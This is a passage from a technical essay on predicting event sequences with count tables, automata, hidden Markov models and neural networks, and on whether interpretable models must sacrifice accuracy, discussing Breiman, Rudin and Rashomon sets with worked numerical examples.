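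A count table can use long and short histories together, but an automaton produced by merging has no shorter history to fall back on. *Efficient MDI Adaptation for n-gram Language Models* (2020) describes the usual method for count tables, called backing off. Suppose c followed the history x,y three times and d followed it once. Subtracting half from each count gives c a probability of 2.5/4 and d a probability of 0.5/4. The remaining quarter goes to steps that never followed x,y, in proportion to their estimated probabilities after y alone. If e and f are the only other possible steps, and e is twice as likely as f after y, e gets 17% and f gets 8%.

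A Petri net can even rule out a step altogether. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* illustrates the danger with a speech recogniser that could never accept the phrase "burnish the", however clearly someone said it, because the phrase was not in its training text.

How much ruling out a possible step hurts a net's accuracy depends on the score used. With the summed Brier score, the expected penalty for predicting probabilities q when the true ones are p is Σ(p − q)². If a net rules out a step with a true probability of 2% and gives that 2% to another step, the penalty is 0.0008. For a step with a probability of 30%, it is 0.18. The 2018 comparison used the Brier score, so ruling out rare steps can have added very little to the nets' error. Most of the error must have come from excluding common steps or from giving allowed steps the wrong probabilities.

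Count tables need a lot of data too. With 24 activities, a table for the last four steps has 331,776 possible histories, about twice the number of events in the loan application log used in the 2018 comparison. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) cites a result for Markov chains of order d over ℓ symbols. With n observations, even the best learner has an error of order

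(ℓᵈ/n) × log(n/ℓᵈ)

on the hardest chain of this kind. The formula suggests that such a table should fail on business logs, but real processes produce only a small fraction of the possible histories. English is less forgiving. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-word histories, and the Penn Treebank has 929,000 training words. Neural networks suffer less from this because they can generalise between similar words.

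### A two-state model with infinitely many predictions

More data would not remove every error, because some HMMs have no exact equivalent among finite deterministic automata. One of the simplest has two hidden states and produces zeros and ones. State A always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. State B either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and returns to A, with probability 1/2 each.

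After a 0, the system is certainly in A. Suppose n ones follow. Every possible route through them has probability (1/2)ⁿ. One route stays in A throughout, and n routes move to B, one for each of the n ones at which the move could happen. The chance of being in B is therefore n/(n+1). Since B emits a 0 half the time,

P(0 after n ones) = n / (2(n+1))

The chance of a 0 is zero at first, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5, and it keeps rising towards 1/2. Because no value repeats, an exact deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every n, and therefore infinitely many states. *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (2011) draws this infinite automaton and gives a formula for other transition probabilities.

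The two-state diagram is easy to understand, but an observer usually can't tell which state the system is in. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) study the same model with zeros and ones swapped in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, and warn that calculating from its states makes the process look more predictable than it is. The system spends half its time in each state. The next symbol is certain in A and has one bit of uncertainty in B, so the average uncertainty would be 0.5 bits for someone who knew the state. For someone who sees only the symbols, it is 0.678 bits.

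By contrast, every prediction of the infinite automaton is traceable, because the state is the number of 1s since the last 0, but the automaton can't be drawn in full. So a small diagram and traceable predictions can be incompatible even without a neural network.

A short formula can replace the infinite diagram in this case, but many other HMMs are harder to summarize. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), HMMs generally have infinitely many predictive states when the symbols do not determine the next state. For a small HMM called mess3, these states form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with smaller and smaller triangles cut out of it. However, Marzen and Crutchfield identify processes that need only finitely many states, for example because the chance of the event stops changing after enough time has passed.

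### The cost of stopping at a few states

An automaton can approximate the two-state HMM by counting the ones since the last 0, using a single last state for all counts of K or more. At a randomly chosen point in a long sequence, the chance that the count is exactly n is (n+1)/2ⁿ⁺². The last state should predict a 0 with probability (K+1)/(2(K+2)), which is the average over the counts it covers, weighted by these chances.

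| States | Last state covers | Its chance of a 0 | Log loss (bits per symbol) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 1/4 | 0.8113 | 0.1334 |
| 2 | 1 or more ones | 1/3 | 0.6887 | 0.0109 |
| 3 | 2 or more | 3/8 | 0.6800 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | 3 or more | 2/5 | 0.6784 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 4 or more | 5/12 | 0.6780 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 5 or more | 3/7 | 0.6779 | 0.00005 |
| infinitely many | – | – | 0.6779 | 0 |

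Exact prediction of this process requires infinitely many states, but a handful of states predict it almost perfectly on average. Two states already remove more than nine tenths of the extra prediction loss. Errors are larger after long runs of ones. After twenty ones, the five-state automaton gives a 0 a probability of 0.42, when the true probability is 0.48, but only about one position in 95,000 comes after twenty or more ones.

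Choosing a single path through the hidden states hurts prediction more than limiting the automaton to two states. After n ones, all n+1 routes are equally probable, so the Viterbi algorithm has no basis for choosing one. Alignment on a Petri net with the same structure would produce the same tie, because every route fits perfectly. A predictor that always picks a route ending in B would give a 0 a probability of 1/2 after any run of ones. Its extra loss is 0.072 bits per symbol, more than six times that of the two-state automaton. In the 2018 comparison, using a single alignment may therefore have hurt the nets more than a limit on the number of states would have.

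For this process, a table for the last K symbols makes the same predictions as the automaton with K+1 states. If the table above continued for ever, its extra costs would add up to 0.147 bits, which is the mutual information between the past and the future. A similar sum holds for any process whose statistics stay constant over time. A longer window never predicts worse if its probabilities are right, so the costs can only fall. With a window of ℓ symbols, the extra cost can therefore be at most

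mutual information / ℓ

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves this bound in a more general form. For an HMM with n states, the mutual information is at most log₂ n bits. Even with 1,024 states, predicting from only the last 100 symbols increases the loss by at most 0.1 bits per symbol, however far back the dependencies reach. For example, if a process endlessly repeats a random sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones, the last 30 symbols are almost always enough to identify its position in the sequence.

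The theorem helps explain why count tables do so well in these comparisons, but learning the table can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the window. The bound also applies only to the average error, which Sharan and colleagues suggest is the wrong measure where long-range dependencies matter most. A language model can achieve a low average error by predicting common words, even if it fails to keep track of a story.

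Even when a small automaton predicts well, its diagram may be arbitrary. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) compares all 36,600 candidate diagrams with one to five states on data from this HMM. After 64 symbols, the two-state automaton in the table above was the most probable, at 53%. After 16,384 symbols, the estimated uncertainty of the next symbol had converged on the true value, but five different five-state diagrams were almost equally probable. The most probable of them had a probability of only 8.6%, and the results were similar after 131,072 symbols. Someone who saw only one of these diagrams could easily mistake its arrangement of states for a fact about the process.

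### Problems that are hard to learn

Automata may also predict less well because they are computationally hard to learn. E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest deterministic automaton consistent with a given set of strings is NP-hard. But an automaton does not have to be the smallest to predict well, and ALERGIA avoids the problem by merging states one pair at a time. According to Alkhammash and colleagues, its running time is at most cubic in the number of strings. Given enough strings, it also finds the correct automaton if one exists, but this does not guarantee good results on a log of ordinary size.

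Prediction itself can also be hard, even when a small automaton generates the data. Suppose data come in blocks of 21 bits. The first 20 are random, and the last records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even, but is wrong 10% of the time. A deterministic automaton with 41 states can generate these blocks, because it only has to track its position in the block and whether the count so far is odd or even. Linear algebra would quickly reveal the secret positions if the last bit were always right, but the errors turn the task into the noisy parity problem, for which no efficient method is known. There are about a million possible sets of positions, and every extra random bit doubles the number.

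In 1994, Kearns and colleagues used the assumed hardness of learning noisy parity to argue that probabilistic automata are hard to learn. Sharan and colleagues use the same assumption, and a related one for large alphabets, to show that for some HMMs no efficient method can predict well on average with much less data than a count table needs. The efficient method for HMM data in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* is based on a Markov model whose history length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

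Richer training data does not always help. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) study a learner that sees only strings from the language but is told, for every prefix, whether it is a complete string and which symbols could come next. These labels give more information than an event log does, and they sometimes make learning trivial. For example, if the rule is that the second bit must be 1 and the fourth must be 0, the labels on a single string reveal the whole rule.

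Each label shows which symbols can come next, but a small change to the language can make almost all the labels useless. Take any set of strings of length N and add one bit to the end. The new language accepts a string if its first N bits belong to the old set or if the added bit is 1. Until the first N bits are complete, both 0 and 1 can always come next, because a final 1 makes any string acceptable. The label carries information only after N bits, when 0 can come next only if those bits belong to the old set. An efficient learner for the new language could therefore also learn the old one. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning some sets described by small automata is as hard as breaking RSA encryption. Bhattamishra and colleagues argued in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible in this setting, but they now say that claim was wrong.

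The result holds even if the learner does not have to produce an automaton, so it applies to neural networks as well. Hardness alone therefore cannot explain why networks predict better than learned grammars. It explains even less on business logs, where count tables predict as well as networks and are learned by simple counting. These theorems also concern the worst case, and a loan process is not designed to be hard to learn. Only Gold's result affects readable models more than networks, because it concerns finding a small automaton.

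### How large an automaton a network can represent

Networks may still have an advantage in how much structure they can store. If a recurrent network has D units and stores each value in k bits, its internal state is a string of kD bits, and each input symbol determines exactly one next state. The network is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. Ten units of eight bits each give about 10²⁴ states.

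This number is an upper limit, and a trained network may use very few of these states. But it shows why the cut-off in the two-state HMM does not limit a network. If x is the current probability of being in B, a 1 changes x to 1/(2 − x) and a 0 resets it to zero. A network that approximates this rule can keep the probability in a single unit, while an automaton needs a separate state for every value.

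Transformers can be far more compact still. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some languages, the smallest recurrent network and the smallest formula in linear temporal logic are exponentially larger than a suitable transformer, and the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

Their construction begins with strings that contain the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, each followed by another symbol. Attention can find the previous number and check that the current one is larger by exactly 1. The same mechanism can find the last place where the current number occurred. This lets the transformer treat the string as a grid, with the numbers labelling the columns, and compare each cell with the one in the row before. With n-bit numbers, a row has 2ⁿ cells, enough to hold a second counter with 2ⁿ bits. The transformer can then require this larger counter to run from all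 zeros to all ones, so even the shortest acceptable string has at least

2^(2ⁿ)

symbols. If an automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer path must visit some state twice and one can cut out the loop. The automaton therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 5, that is over 4 billion, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

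The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses hand-built, idealised transformers that accept or reject strings, and each attention head picks exactly one position. They leave open whether training would find such compact solutions. Automata can also do better than this kind of transformer. For example, a two-state automaton can determine whether a string of a's has even length, which these transformers cannot do.

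Predicting business logs seems to require little of this capacity, since a short count table predicts most of them almost as well as the networks do. English text seems to require more of it, since the networks predict it clearly better.

Compactness also makes a model harder to check. A program can decide in polynomial time whether two deterministic automata accept the same language, or whether an automaton accepts anything. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both questions are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size.

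## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

Discovered Petri nets predict poorly partly because the algorithms that produce them are designed for something other than prediction, and a small automaton may lack the states that exact prediction needs. These explanations concern particular models, but many researchers believe that models in general must be harder to understand to predict better. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart in which performance falls as explainability rises. Rudin objects that the chart contains no data and its axes have no units.

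### Breiman's case for a trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman argued for a trade-off in an essay on two cultures of statistical modelling (Breiman, 2001). He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. When he showed a room of Colorado judges a tree of the causes of court delays, one of them recognised a slow district in it. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. A forest consists of 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, which vote on the answer, and nobody can follow that many trees at once.

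The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on each of the ten datasets Breiman tried. The table gives the error rates for five of them.

| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman concluded that simple and interpretable functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". He did not think people should settle for the simpler model, because he saw the goal as accurate information, which they can also get by testing a black box. For example, they can shuffle the values of a variable and measure how much the errors increase.

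### What a restriction costs and what it saves

There is also a mathematical argument for a trade-off. Let H be the set of models a learner can choose from, H_I the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the expected error of model h on new data. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

min R(h) over H_I ≥ min R(h) over H

This holds for any definition of interpretability. But it compares the best model in each set, and a learner with limited data cannot be sure of finding either. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, therefore split the error of the learned model ĥ into two parts:

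R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)]

The first term is the approximation error, which remains even if the learner finds the best model in the set. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model using a finite sample. Restricting the set raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit chance patterns in the sample. Accuracy falls only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

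For example, suppose c follows the history x,a 50% of the time and y,a 60% of the time. One count table has a row for each history, and a simpler one has a single row for both. If both histories are equally common in the data, the average squared error of each table's estimate of the probability of c is as follows.

| Observations of each history | Two rows | One row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0245 | 0.0148 |
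| 49 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

With one row, 0.0025 of the error is approximation error, which more data cannot remove, and the rest is estimation error. The simpler table is better up to 49 observations and worse after that, so the same restriction can reduce error on a small log and increase it on a large one.

Breiman's essay includes a case where restricting a model lowered its error. On data from 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression had an error of 17.4% with all 19 variables and 15.7% with only one. The improvement amounts to fewer than three patients, and Breiman had used a random forest on the same data to pick the variable. The forest itself had a lower error than both, at 12.3%.

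The standard bound on estimation error is proportional to √(C/m), where C is the capacity (a measure of flexibility) of the set of models and m is the number of training examples. If m is much larger than C, estimation error is already small, so choosing from a smaller, interpretable set can reduce it only slightly. The smaller set can also lose its advantage if the wider set contains a nearly perfect model, because the wider set's bound may then be proportional to C/m. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the capacity is 100 for the wider set and 25 for the interpretable one. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for the wider set if it contains a nearly perfect model, and 0.05 for the interpretable set if it does not.

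Optimisation error arises when a program cannot find the model that best fits the training data in the time available. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate it with rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)", which join three groups of conditions with "or". Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient program can always learn such rules and write them in this form. A program can learn them efficiently if it may instead write each rule as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each a choice of three, such as "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 possible conditions of this kind. Both forms can express the rule exactly, so the approximation error is the same, but the readable form is harder to find. The smallest automaton for a set of strings is also hard to find.

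This treatment simplifies interpretability by assuming that every model is either interpretable or not, regardless of its training data. It also leaves out the interpretability of single predictions, the sense in which a large count table is interpretable.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a list of three rules based on age and past crimes is equally accurate.

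Rudin also objects to testing models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. None of the comparisons of sequence models described so far allowed for such improvement, because the researchers did not revise their logs after reading the models.

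Another objection is that accuracy comparisons may use poor examples of interpretable models. Breiman's single trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman confused the performance of CART with that of decision trees in general. Programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. A similar confusion is possible with sequence models, for example if a single ALERGIA automaton or a Petri net discovered with default settings is taken to represent all readable models.

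The argument is weaker for data that isn't in tables. Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the input is raw pixels or sound. Rudin does describe an image classifier that is about as accurate as the network it came from and can justify its answers by comparing, say, a bird's head with typical heads from the training pictures. But this classifier is still a deep network, and a person could not work through all its calculations. An interpretable model that loses no accuracy is easier to find if the definition of interpretability can change with the domain.

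### When many models are nearly equally good

Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman therefore warned against treating any one of them as the truth.

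Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used the same effect to argue that accurate simple models often exist. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

where L is the average loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set. Their argument has three premises:

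- The Rashomon set is large.
- The simple models are spread throughout F, so that every good complex model has a simple one close to it.
- The loss changes smoothly, so that models close to each other have similar losses.

If all three conditions hold, the Rashomon set contains simple models. To illustrate, they treat the simple models as a random sample from a class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the class is good, a sample of 526 gives a 99% probability that the best simple model will do nearly as well as the best in the class. If only 0.1% is good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

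Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample in practice. If they are all far from the good models, even a large Rashomon set will not contain one. They also admit that most of their conditions are hard to check, and suggest running several standard algorithms as a practical test. If these perform similarly without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

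In a later paper, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisy data make large Rashomon sets more common. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job. A short calculation shows one reason to expect this. If a share ρ of yes-or-no answers is flipped at random, a model with error e now has the error

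ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

If 20% of the answers are flipped, two models' error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three, so with a tolerance of four points, the worse model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

In their main argument, noise makes the loss more variable, which widens the gap between training and test results. An analyst who notices this gap will switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, and a larger share of the models in a simpler class tends to be good. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the researchers allowed more complex models. When they flipped up to 25% of the answers in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Those experiments counted only right and wrong answers, whereas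 sequence models usually have to give probabilities.

### Testing the argument on sequences

The loan applications in the 2018 comparison by Tax and colleagues fit the argument well. A set of count tables (AKOM), the window-based automaton, an LSTM and a GRU are the only models with Brier scores within 0.001 of the best. These are very different kinds of model, which is the practical sign of a large Rashomon set, and two of them have states that a reader can look up. The tolerance is arbitrary, though. Halving it would exclude the GRU, and doubling it would add the second-order Markov chain.

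These scores do not measure the Rashomon set, because they come from test data and the set is defined by training loss. Four models are also too few to establish what share of all possible models is good. The example also shows that an accurate simple model may exist without being the kind a reader wants. The best Petri net would qualify only if the tolerance were more than ten times as large, so the accuracy of a count table does not help someone who needs a process diagram.

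In the 2025 essay, Rudin groups language with images as problems without noise, in which the input determines the answer. This may be true of deciding which language a text is in, but predicting the next word in English is noisy by Rudin's own definition, because many different words can follow the same beginning of a sentence. Simple models still do much worse at it, as the Penn Treebank scores showed.

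The premise that every good complex model has a simple one close to it fails for English. Researchers can train many networks that predict English about equally well, but no known count table or readable grammar comes near the best of them. This does not refute Rudin's argument, because Rudin says the simpler class must be able to represent the complex one well enough. But it shows that noise alone does not guarantee an accurate simple model. The argument also assumes a smooth loss, and log loss violates this assumption, because lowering a probability from 0.001 to zero hardly changes the model but can make its loss infinite. The Brier score does not have this problem.

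Even if an accurate simple model exists, it may be impractical to find, as in the noisy parity problem. Most of the evidence for the Rashomon argument comes from tests of decision trees, linear models and polynomials on tabular data. The results on business logs suggest that the argument extends to some sequences, but there is no comparable evidence for language.

### Three claims about the trade-off

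People who disagree about the trade-off are often defending or attacking different claims:

- Interpretable models are less accurate on average.
- The best interpretable model is less accurate than the best model of any kind.
- Making a given model more interpretable lowers its accuracy.

Breiman's table and the poor results of most Petri nets in 2018 support the claim about averages. But an average depends on which models and datasets go into it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods on a large collection of datasets and found a clear and consistent ranking for predicting a number, but no stable ranking for predicting a category, which is closer to predicting the next symbol. The average of all interpretable models is also little help to someone choosing a model for one hospital, who needs to know how the best candidate performs there.

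Only the claim about the best models matters for that choice. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and that interpretability then requires giving up some accuracy. This loss is close to zero on most business logs if a traceable count table is interpretable enough, but it is large for English text.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research that used tabular data. Random forests beat the main transparent method by an average of less than 5% in accuracy, and by less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls the difference modest, but an AUC difference near 0.1 would be substantial, because AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The review also describes a study of real policy problems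 that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The interpretable models in that study were not inherently easier to explain, so accepting lower accuracy to use one may not improve understanding.

A fair test of the best models must tune all of them with equal care. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses a suitable design to compare a new interpretable model with two kinds of boosted trees and two other interpretable methods. The researchers divide each dataset into five parts, test on one part at a time, and choose every model's settings using only the other four, so no model can benefit from a lucky setting on the test data. The 2018 comparison did not meet this standard because it tuned its models unequally.

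The weight-sparse transformers support the claim that making a given model more interpretable reduces its accuracy, since a larger share of zeros made their circuits smaller and their predictions worse. But this does not always happen. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies networks that base their answers on concepts a person can name, plus a side channel for other information. On a task of adding handwritten digits, one version was almost perfect in both accuracy and the paper's measure of interpretability. The accuracy of a related model depended on how many rules it could learn.

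Making a model simpler can raise its accuracy, up to a point. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes KernelICL, which adapts a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known examples, and a person can inspect the examples with the most weight. When all the examples have equal weight, accuracy averages only about 70% across 55 datasets. The settings chosen for accuracy concentrate the weight on the equivalent of 11% to 29% of the examples. With 1,000 examples, that still leaves at least 110 to inspect, and reducing the number further lowers accuracy. The loss of accuracy also depends on the method. When both relied on a similar number of examples, a version of KernelICL was about five percentage points more accurate than the standard nearest-neighbour method, because it had learned to judge better which examples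 are similar.
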